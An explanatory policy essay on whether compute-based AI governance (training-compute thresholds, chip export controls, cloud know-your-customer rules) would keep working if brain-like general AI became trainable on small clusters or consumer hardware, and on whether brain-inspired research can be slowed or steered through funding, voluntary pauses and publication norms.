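# Governing general AI that can be trained with little computing power

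## What do controls on computing power do, and why do they depend on scale?

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence (AI) by regulating the computing power, or compute, that developers need to build and run it. It became a serious policy in October 2022, when the United States barred sales of the most capable AI chips to Chinese organisations. Since then, the European Union and California have passed laws with duties that apply above a set amount of compute, and American rules have begun to cover renting chips as well as selling them. These measures are based on the assumption that training an advanced AI takes thousands of specialised chips, which some researchers expect to stop being true.

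### Training, inference and FLOP

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a network. In training, a computer runs data through the network and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. Inference is using the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but popular services produce so many answers that most AI compute goes to inference, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

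Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, a computer performs to produce a model. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020. It performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, so one A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take a thousand A100s running continuously for a year. A real run would take longer, because chips operate well below their top speed during training.

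"AI chip" usually means a processor built for data centres, not the graphics card in a gaming computer, though the two are closely related. A cluster is a set of chips connected so that they work as one system. The usual unit of capacity is Nvidia's H100, which was the standard AI chip from 2023 to 2025 and is roughly three times as fast as the A100.

General AI, or AGI, is a system that could learn and do nearly any intellectual work that people do. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical version whose learning algorithm works on the same principles as the human brain's. People learn from far less data than language models need, and a brain uses about as much power as a dim light bulb. Some researchers therefore infer that a brain-like system might need very little computing power to train. Nobody has built one, so the amount is uncertain. Two cases matter for policy. In the small-cluster stage,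 a few dozen AI chips or fewer are enough to train a dangerous general AI. In the consumer-hardware stage, ordinary home computers are enough.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk". The company providing the model must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

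The United States set a threshold before Europe did. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) and to share the results of their safety tests. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

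California filled part of the gap. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a first bill, SB 1047, in 2024, partly because he doubted that regulation should be based on the number of computations. A year later he signed SB 53, which still uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Since January 2026, developers above that threshold have had to publish a report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

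All of this depends on developers' own compute figures. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check a reported figure or detect an unreported training run.

People disagree about whether compute thresholds are a good idea. Heim and Koessler defend them as a first filter because a developer can calculate training compute cheaply and estimate it before training starts, and an outside party such as a cloud company can check it. Training compute also rises with cost, so the burden falls on firms that can afford it. They think tests of a model's actual abilities, rather than the threshold, should determine which safeguards it needs. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer soon after the SB 1047 veto, also defends thresholds as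 a filter. It argues that without one, regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, which would hurt start-ups most.

*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional from spring 2024, argues against thresholds, partly because of the incentives they create. American law regulates banks more strictly as they get bigger, which more or less works because banks want to grow. AI developers, however, already want to spend less on compute, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. The essay cites an open model from the company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly one eighteenth of the parameters. If regulators raise the threshold as the largest models grow, it will only ever cover a few big firms, while smaller ones reach the same capabilities unobserved. If they leave it unchanged, falling costs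 will gradually bring much of the industry under regulation.

The two camps disagree less than the titles suggest. Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude proxy for risk and that better algorithms make a threshold less effective over time. They also cite estimates that improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning typically takes about 1% of the original compute. They expect thresholds to become less effective gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

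Much depends on that expectation. Their claim that thresholds are hard to evade holds "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", and a brain-like algorithm would be a different one. Transformer similarly answers the worry about secret training by arguing that a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it. Neither argument covers a model that costs a few thousand dollars to train. Lowering the threshold enough to cover such a model would not help much, because it would also cover university laboratories and hobbyists, and the main attraction of thresholds was that they spared these groups.

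### Export controls on chips

American export controls are older than the thresholds and change more often. Rules issued in October 2022 and tightened a year later stopped sales to China of the chips most useful for AI and restricted the equipment for making them. They covered data-centre chips but not consumer products such as gaming cards. In its last days, the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

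Two rules from 2026 define the present position. The first took effect on 15 January. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials of that bureau, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, stopped presuming that they would refuse licences for China and began to judge applications case by case. The change applies to Nvidia's H200, an improved H100, and to chips of similar or lower performance. The exporter must certify several things:

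- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before they leave.
- The buyer will check its own customers, so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely.

The exporter must also list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Under this policy, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but it has since stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company's interim chief executive gave no reason for stopping.

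The second rule concerns renting. The Bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy certain chips could therefore rent them in a third country. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to deliver advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the cut-off for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The January rule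 covers chips rated below 21,000 units, so reaching the cut-off would take more than 570 of them. Linked data centres count together towards the cut-off. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk that chips will be passed on. Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if monthly reports accompany the shipments. Congress may add more controls. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. None of the three is law yet,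 but one would prohibit sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

### Know-your-customer rules

Know-your-customer rules for compute would require companies that rent out chips to establish who their customers are and report suspicious ones, much as banks must. In one proposal Ansari describes, a cloud company would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approached a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

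The 2023 executive order, the first serious American attempt at customer checks, instructed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any who trained very large models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not completed it when Trump revoked the order a year later. The two 2026 rules use export control instead. The January rule requires the Chinese buyer of the chips to check its customers. The November rule has no separate identification duty, but a data-centre operator that wants to buy advanced chips now has good reason to find out where its customers' parent companies are.

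Ansari identifies two weaknesses in oversight through cloud providers. A customer turned away by one provider can divide the work among several others or go to another country, and cloud records don't cover chips that a developer owns and keeps on its own premises. A project that needs only a few dozen chips can avoid this oversight by buying them, and if it rents them instead, it looks like any other small customer.

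### What makes compute governable

Sastry and colleagues give the standard account of why governments chose to control AI through compute. An AI developer also needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. A chip is a physical object, so if one laboratory has it, another does not. The paper lists four properties of compute that follow from this or add to it.

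Compute is detectable, because large-scale training needs thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can keep chips from a particular buyer. It is quantifiable, because chips and operations can be counted. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a handful of companies dominating chip design, chip manufacture and the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

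The last two properties do not depend on the size of a project. Operations can be counted the same way on any computer, and the same few factories would still make the chips. But counting operations is only useful if someone knows the project exists, and controlling future production does not restrict the use of chips already sold.

Detectability and excludability do depend on size. A project with 32 H100s, which would fall within the small-cluster stage, would draw up to 700 watts per chip, or about 22 kilowatts in total before cooling. That is roughly the load of two or three home chargers for electric cars, too little to stand out in satellite images or electricity company records. Running at top speed, the cluster would need ten years to reach the European threshold and a century to reach the Californian one. Its total processing performance would be under 6% of the cut-off in the November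 2026 rule. An export ban could still make 32 chips harder to obtain in China, but it does not stop anyone in a country where they are freely on sale. At the consumer-hardware stage, even that obstacle disappears because the controls deliberately exclude gaming chips. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that such chips were becoming powerful enough for some of the uses the controls were meant to prevent.

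They left the gap at the bottom deliberately. The first safeguard they recommend is to exclude small-scale computing from compute governance altogether, because monitoring it would threaten personal privacy. They wrote that governments would probably need other tools for small uses of compute that could still do great harm. They were thinking of specialised systems, such as AI for military use, and not of general AI that needs little hardware.

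## How far would training costs have to fall before these controls stop working?

Compute controls stop working once a small group can train a dangerous AI on hardware that nobody monitors. We can easily calculate how much training a given set of chips can do, but how much a dangerous AI would need is much harder to determine. Estimates of how fast that amount is falling range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

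### What sixteen chips can do

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes far stricter controls than any government has adopted. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require inspectors to approve those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Owners would have to keep any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility.

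The limit of sixteen chips is a compromise. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would not exceed the limit by accident. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. The authors think investigators could probably find a cluster of 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be really difficult to find.

If sixteen H100s run at half their top speed in a low-precision number format, they perform about 1.4 × 10^21 floating-point operations (FLOP) a day. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. An unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the level where inspection begins, but would take impractically long to reach the banned level.

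Better training methods upset this balance by reducing the compute needed for a given capability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that this requirement falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If it falls by a factor of r each year, a thousandfold reduction takes ln(1000)/ln(r) years. The table applies this formula to a capability that requires 10^25 FLOP today.

| Training compute needed | Time on sixteen H100s | Years until the cost falls this far, at 3-fold a year | At 60-fold a year |
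|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 20 years | 0 | 0 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 73 days | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 7.3 days | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 hours | 8.4 | 2.2 |

A treaty could respond by lowering its limits, but it could not do so for long. Scher and colleagues point out that the size of cluster inspectors must monitor shrinks as fast as training costs fall. If costs fell 3-fold a year, a limit of sixteen chips would have to drop to one chip after two and a half years. At 60-fold a year, that would take eight months. Their treaty therefore also restricts research into better algorithms.

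Compute needs can also fall suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut them 7.2-fold in one step, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A new method that cut them 1,000-fold would move a capability from the 10^25 row to the 10^22 row at once.

Costs might not need to fall that far. Barnett warns that developers may learn to spread one training run across many small clusters, each within the permitted size. A group could then use a large amount of compute without owning a large cluster.

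### Which controls fail at which cost

A cluster of 32 H100s performs about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a hundred days, so a dangerous capability has reached the small-cluster stage if training it takes less compute than that. A single H100 would take nearly four months to perform 10^22 FLOP, and gaming cards are slower, so the consumer-hardware stage begins somewhere below 10^22 FLOP.

Compute thresholds fail well before either stage. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is a factor of 10 below the European threshold and 100 below the Californian one, although a developer would still need more than 800 H100s to train it in two weeks. The European Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk without relying on its training compute. But Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that this probably depends on officials having a few leading companies to watch.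 With thousands of possible developers, officials would not know which ones to check.

The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies fails next. Its cut-off equals about 760 H100s, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in roughly 15 days. Once training a dangerous model takes less computing power than that, a customer can do it in a data centre below the cut-off. Know-your-customer checks also stop being useful by the time a small cluster is enough to train such a model.

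Export controls last longest. They still hinder buyers in China at the small-cluster stage, though smugglers would need to move only a few boxes. They fail completely only at the consumer-hardware stage. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### The argument for a sudden fall

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AGI, expects training costs to fall to about that level in one jump. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) guesses that a developer could train an AI as capable and as fast as a person from scratch on roughly one gaming card. He estimates that this would take 1,000 times less computing power than training the language models of 2022. OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4 that year, so his estimate implies about 2 × 10^22. In practice, he expects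 researchers to use about ten H100s for a couple of weeks. At the rate used above, ten H100s would take 23 days, which is close to his estimate. He thinks tens of thousands of actors around the world could use the method once it is known and developed.

His main reason is that the human brain already does this. Its learning algorithm must be simple enough to fit in a fairly small genome, yet that same design, unmodified, allowed people to invent farming, science and rockets. He also notes that different learning algorithms need different amounts of compute to reach the same performance, so the compute used to train language models is little evidence of how much another kind of algorithm would need. The figure of one gaming card comes from his views on what computations the brain performs, which he explains elsewhere and does not defend in the essay.

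Byrnes could have underestimated the hardware needed by a factor of 100 and still be right that present controls would miss the project. If training takes ten times as much computing power as estimated, 23 H100s could train the system in a hundred days, which is still within the small-cluster stage. If it takes a hundred times as much, the run would need about 230 H100s for the same period. That is too many for a hobbyist, but the run would still fall below every legal threshold and below the cut-off in the November rule.

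He also expects little warning. He thinks that once the new method does anything impressive, another 0 to 30 person-years of work would turn it into superintelligence, probably within two years. These estimates exclude finding the method and making it useful, which he considers most of the work. In 2025, he guessed that superintelligence was probably 5 to 25 years away.

Byrnes expects the final stretch to be short because of how he thinks such a system would learn. Language models gain most of their abilities by imitating human writing, so they become useful early but do not easily go beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and getting it far beyond that took little more. If he is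 right, governments would not have years to write new rules while moderately dangerous versions were visible.

### Reasons to doubt it

Such an efficient method would be very profitable, so the fact that nobody has found one is some reason to doubt that it is possible. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive through a sudden breakthrough that could have come years earlier, but he offers a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He adds that researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data before Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. These examples show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but not that anyone is about to find this one. Decades of unsuccessful work on the brain's algorithm could equally mean that it will take decades more.

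A critic replying to Byrnes's essay raises a more practical objection. The critic expects the first versions of any new method to be inefficient and to work only with huge amounts of compute. On this view, somebody would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the new method with the imitation that language models use, which would make progress smoother. The critic also disputes the comparison with board games, estimating that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman level at Go takes 30 to 300 times more compute.

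If the critic is right, the first dangerous brain-like system would appear in a large data centre, where governments could still find it. They would then have perhaps a year before cheaper versions were beyond their control.

Experiments also suggest that past progress depended on scale. The 3-fold estimate comes from a 2024 analysis of hundreds of language models, which put the total reduction in compute from better algorithms at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for that reduction. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time, for instance by replacing a newer technique with an older one, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same score. They also compared transformers with the LSTM, an older network design. Together, the improvements they tested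 reduced compute by less than 10-fold at small scale. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold.

Much of the missing saving appeared in comparisons of larger models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer at a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much at a higher level. Extending the trend to the budgets of 2023 accounted for a total saving of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data made up 88% of this on a logarithmic scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates how savings can grow with scale, using invented numbers: a technique might save 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4-fold in one of 10^25.

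If future improvements follow this pattern, large companies will benefit most and costs for small groups will fall more slowly than average. Compute controls would then last longer than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on computing power might slow the discovery of better algorithms.

However, the "small scale" in their experiments is far below what a small cluster can do. They measured the modest savings at around 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP, which sixteen H100s perform in under a second. The 3,360-fold saving is their estimate for 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the same chips reach in under ten days. A group with sixteen H100s would therefore already get most of the benefit. The estimate covers no improvements after 2023, and it is an extrapolation, since their largest transformer had 29 million parameters.

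More recently, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models at an intermediate scale, with up to 10^19 FLOP, combining public methods and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better methods reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two savings multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that pace, a thousandfold reduction would take eleven years instead of six. But small groups could make these savings too, because the methods and datasets are public.

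None of this rules out a jump of the kind Byrnes describes. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress was uneven, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. They think future progress may also depend on fundamentally new designs.

### What the 2026 data add

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress for AI companies. Pretraining is the first and usually largest part of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text, and loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. On a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

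Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss can fall because a company uses more compute or because it uses compute more efficiently, but only greater efficiency makes training cheaper for everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks more efficient use of compute is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

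The steep fall may be partly a one-off catch-up. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Once it solved the problem, according to gw, it applied the accumulated research all at once and used spare computing power for a series of larger runs.

Other measures do not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two indices of what models can do have stayed on trend, and METR's researchers have only a tentative explanation for the difference. Loss also misses some progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results.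 OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

The OpenAI data are more relevant to who might find a cheaper method. Byrnes believes that language models will never become superintelligent and expects them to help with the search only as ordinary research tools, but his conclusion about cost does not depend on that. Pachocki wrote that "fundamental pretraining advancements" could conceivably arrive in quick succession as soon as 2027, and Lorica reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to them. Davidson (2026) estimates in *Updates from METR report* that AI has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research, though he thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow that research later. A language model could therefore discover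 the method that replaces language models. This would probably happen inside a large company, which would have the first chance to use the method or keep it secret.

### What remains uncertain

The table starts from 10^25 FLOP, but nobody knows whether training a dangerous general AI with today's methods would take that much compute, or more. If the true figure is 10^27, governments gain about four years if the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, but only about one year if it falls 60-fold. Researchers have measured progress mainly in very small experiments or in the largest models, with much less evidence for the range between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, where a small cluster would operate.

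The cost of training a brain-like system is even more uncertain, because nobody has a working method whose cost can be measured. Governments would have several years of data to act on if language model costs fell, but they might have none if a new method appeared. Barnett classifies both kinds of progress as almost impossible to reverse and warns that governments may not know when they have passed the point of no return.

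## Can brain-inspired research be slowed or steered before an efficient method is found?

If a brain-like training method could appear with almost no warning, governments would have to act before anyone finds it. They could try to slow the search or influence which discoveries come first. Slowing the search would be hard because private investors now pay for much of it and many of the experiments need little equipment. Influencing the order of discoveries is more promising because it can help even if nobody else cooperates.

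### Who does the research and who pays for it

Most neuroscience has little to do with building AI. The relevant parts are research on how the brain learns and a branch of computer science that looks for methods needing far less data or power than language models do.

The BRAIN Initiative of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, is a major public funder of brain research, including maps of how brain cells connect. Its budget fell from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) reports that it rose to $429 million in 2026, but $195 million of that came from a 2016 law that provides nothing after the 2026 fiscal year. According to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*,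 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million for 2027 to make up for the loss.

Private investors have moved quickly to fund brain-inspired AI. Flourish, a start-up that the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and a former Amazon executive founded in 2025, raised $500 million to develop brain-inspired models that use much less power, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. That is more than the BRAIN Initiative's entire 2026 budget. Jeff Bezos provided about a fifth of the money, and the other investors included GV, a venture-capital arm of Google's parent company. GV also invested in Flapping Airplanes, which raised $180 million to build AI that learns from less data. Flapping Airplanes estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. Another start-up, Core Automation, was seeking up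 to $1 billion for similar work.

The biggest long-term commitment comes from the Astera Institute, a research funder co-founded by the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) promises more than $1 billion over a decade for brain-inspired general AI. Astera has also announced more than $600 million over a decade for a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, who studies how the brain recognises faces and objects. The two teams will work closely together so that findings about the brain can guide the engineering.

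A method that needs less data or power does not always need less training compute. It could learn from fewer examples but use far more computation on each one. But a brain-like algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects would need little data, power or compute, so these groups are working in the area where he thinks someone will eventually find one.

### Which discoveries should come first

Differential development means speeding up research that makes a technology safer, relative to research that makes it more powerful. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) applies the idea to neuroscience. In Byrnes's theory, the cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum run large learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain, among other things, inborn circuits that make things feel good or bad, and the signals from these circuits determine what the rest of the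 brain learns to want.

AI developers make the same distinction in reinforcement learning. A learning algorithm searches for behavior that earns the most reward, and a separate piece of code, the reward function, defines what counts as reward. Someone who understood only the cortex might be able to build a very capable system without knowing how to make it care about people. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem first, especially how they produce social instincts such as compassion. He hopes the cortex's learning algorithm will remain unknown for much longer.

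He says nearly all the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms now study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum instead. He also thinks the cortex is easier to understand than the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex repeats much the same structure throughout, while the other two contain hundreds of circuits that each do something different.

It is not obvious how inborn circuits could produce something as sophisticated as a social motive. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* gives the example of a researcher who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist, even though the hypothalamus has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that other circuits learn to predict how the hypothalamus and brainstem will react to whatever the person is thinking about. With experience, these circuits connect learned ideas, such as "colleague", to inborn reactions.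 If engineers understood how this works in humans, they might be able to design rewards that keep an AI friendly while it learns new concepts.

The evidence for this theory is suggestive but incomplete. The *Asterisk* essay cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if evolution had stored detailed instructions there. A Harvard laboratory has also identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that produce something like loneliness. Testing the whole theory would probably take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

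Connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, would supply those maps. Byrnes supports it because he thinks it would help safety much more than capability. In the cortex, the connections mainly record what an animal has learned, like the parameters of a trained model, and reveal the learning algorithm only indirectly. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, he wants to understand the circuits themselves. Researchers have mapped few of these circuits in detail, except those that matter for a well-studied condition, such as the hunger circuits involved in obesity.

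Good maps would also bring closer whole brain emulation, the simulation of a particular brain on a computer. Byrnes would prefer this to an artificial mind with unfamiliar motives, but he doubts that it will come first, because anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could already build a brain-like AGI. The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes work on emulation but accepts that connectomics may be an exception.

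Other parts of Byrnes's writing give reasons to be less confident. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that once someone understands the brain's algorithm in outline, 100,000 existing papers on its details will help developers past any remaining difficulties. New maps would add to that literature, though he thinks they would add little about the cortex, because so much has already been written about it. That could change if AI makes the maps much more informative. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to enable sophisticated simulations of neural circuits. If those simulations showed how the cortex learns, connectomics would speed up progress in AI capabilities as well.

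The maps may also come too late. In 2023, Byrnes thought it was "not crazy" to hope for a map of a whole primate brain in the 2020s and a human one in the 2030s. A software engineer at the Princeton laboratory that led the mapping of an adult fruit fly's brain replied that mapping a whole mouse brain might take about a decade, and a primate brain perhaps a few decades. People still have to correct the automated maps.

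Even a complete understanding of social instincts might not solve the problem. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2025) worries that these instincts produce decent behaviour only in beings that think at human speed and live in a society where no individual is too powerful. A superintelligence would meet neither condition. He is unsure whether the plan can work, but he has no better one.

### Grant conditions and redirected money

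A public funder such as the NIH could follow Byrnes's priorities without banning any research. It could set aside money for mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem, and require a review of AI risks before funding work on the cortex's learning algorithm. Grant agencies already choose between projects, and scientists who depend on their grants have a strong reason to comply.

The American government has used its funding this way to limit dangerous biology research. In October 2014, it stopped paying for new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review.

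Stem-cell research shows how easily other funders can replace a government's grants. In 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Three years later, California's voters approved $3 billion of state funding for stem-cell research. Brain-inspired AI research already has other funders, and they would probably welcome scientists who had lost a government grant.

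Cutting neuroscience budgets would be a crude way to slow the search for an efficient method. The BRAIN Initiative lost more than half its annual budget between 2023 and 2025, for reasons unrelated to AI, and an overall cut like that threatens research on the hypothalamus as well as the cortex. Cutting budgets would also harm patients. Jennifer French, who chairs the coalition behind the 2026 letter to Congress, argues that less research today means fewer treatments later. Jain and Lichtman hope that wiring maps will reveal subtle signs of neurological and psychiatric disease.

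Redirecting money would do less medical harm, because the research Byrnes favours has medical uses too. The *Asterisk* essay suggests that addiction, obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression may partly be faults in the brain's internal teaching signals. Much disease research also doesn't need a theory of learning. Rice (2026), in *Allen Institute Launches $400M Brain Health Accelerator*, describes a 14-year programme on Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and similar diseases that centres on genetic medicines. Redirection would still do some medical harm, since knowing how the cortex learns could help people recover from strokes. A funder could exempt such projects, but they may reveal the most about the cortex's learning algorithm.

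### The Asilomar precedent

The best-known voluntary pause in science concerned genetic engineering. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would combine bacterial DNA with DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses.

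The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, roughly 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, but that a few experiments should still wait. In 1976, the NIH turned the precautions into guidelines for the laboratories it funded.

Laboratories generally observed the pause, partly because few of them had mastered the technique and their leaders knew one another. The people asking for restraint were also giving up experiments of their own, and Berg had already put one off. The letter named particular experiments, so a scientist could tell whether a colleague was ignoring it. Everyone also knew that a meeting would soon decide what came next. By the time of the meeting, biologists had practical ways to make the work safer, such as sealed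 laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

A pause on brain-inspired AI would lack most of these advantages. Nobody knows which experiments to postpone, because nobody knows what the algorithm looks like. A neuroscientist modelling how the cortex predicts sounds might be closer to finding it than a start-up that openly aims for AGI, or might be far from finding it. There is also no equivalent of the weakened bacteria. If the pause had to last until someone knew how to make a brain-like system safe, it might last for decades.

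Commercial pressure is the other difference. Berg wrote in 2008 that most of the field's scientists in the 1970s worked for public institutions and could speak without worrying about an employer's interests. He thought this approach would come too late once company scientists dominated a field. Flourish and Flapping Airplanes have investors who expect results.

The closest attempt in AI was an open letter in March 2023 that called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. It eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but the leading companies carried on. The proposed pause would not have applied to small brain-inspired models. In fact, the letter asked developers to focus on making AI more robust and interpretable, which is how some researchers working on brain-inspired models describe their work.

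A narrower agreement might work better. Publicly funded laboratories could promise not to scale up any model of the cortex that had taught itself a range of tasks. Like Berg's letter, the agreement would name a specific experiment to avoid, but it would not bind the start-ups.

### Journals and conferences

Journals and conferences can discourage research more easily than they can stop it. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began asking authors to discuss the possible harms of their work. An American advisory board went further in biology in 2011, when it asked two leading journals to withhold details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The board changed its position the next year after the scientists revised their papers, and both journals published them in full.

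Computer scientists can share results without a journal by posting their papers and code online. Byrnes thinks AGI will be developed through the work of researchers who share toy models this way, meaning small programs that demonstrate an idea but have no practical use. Such a paper is usually public before a journal editor can reject it.

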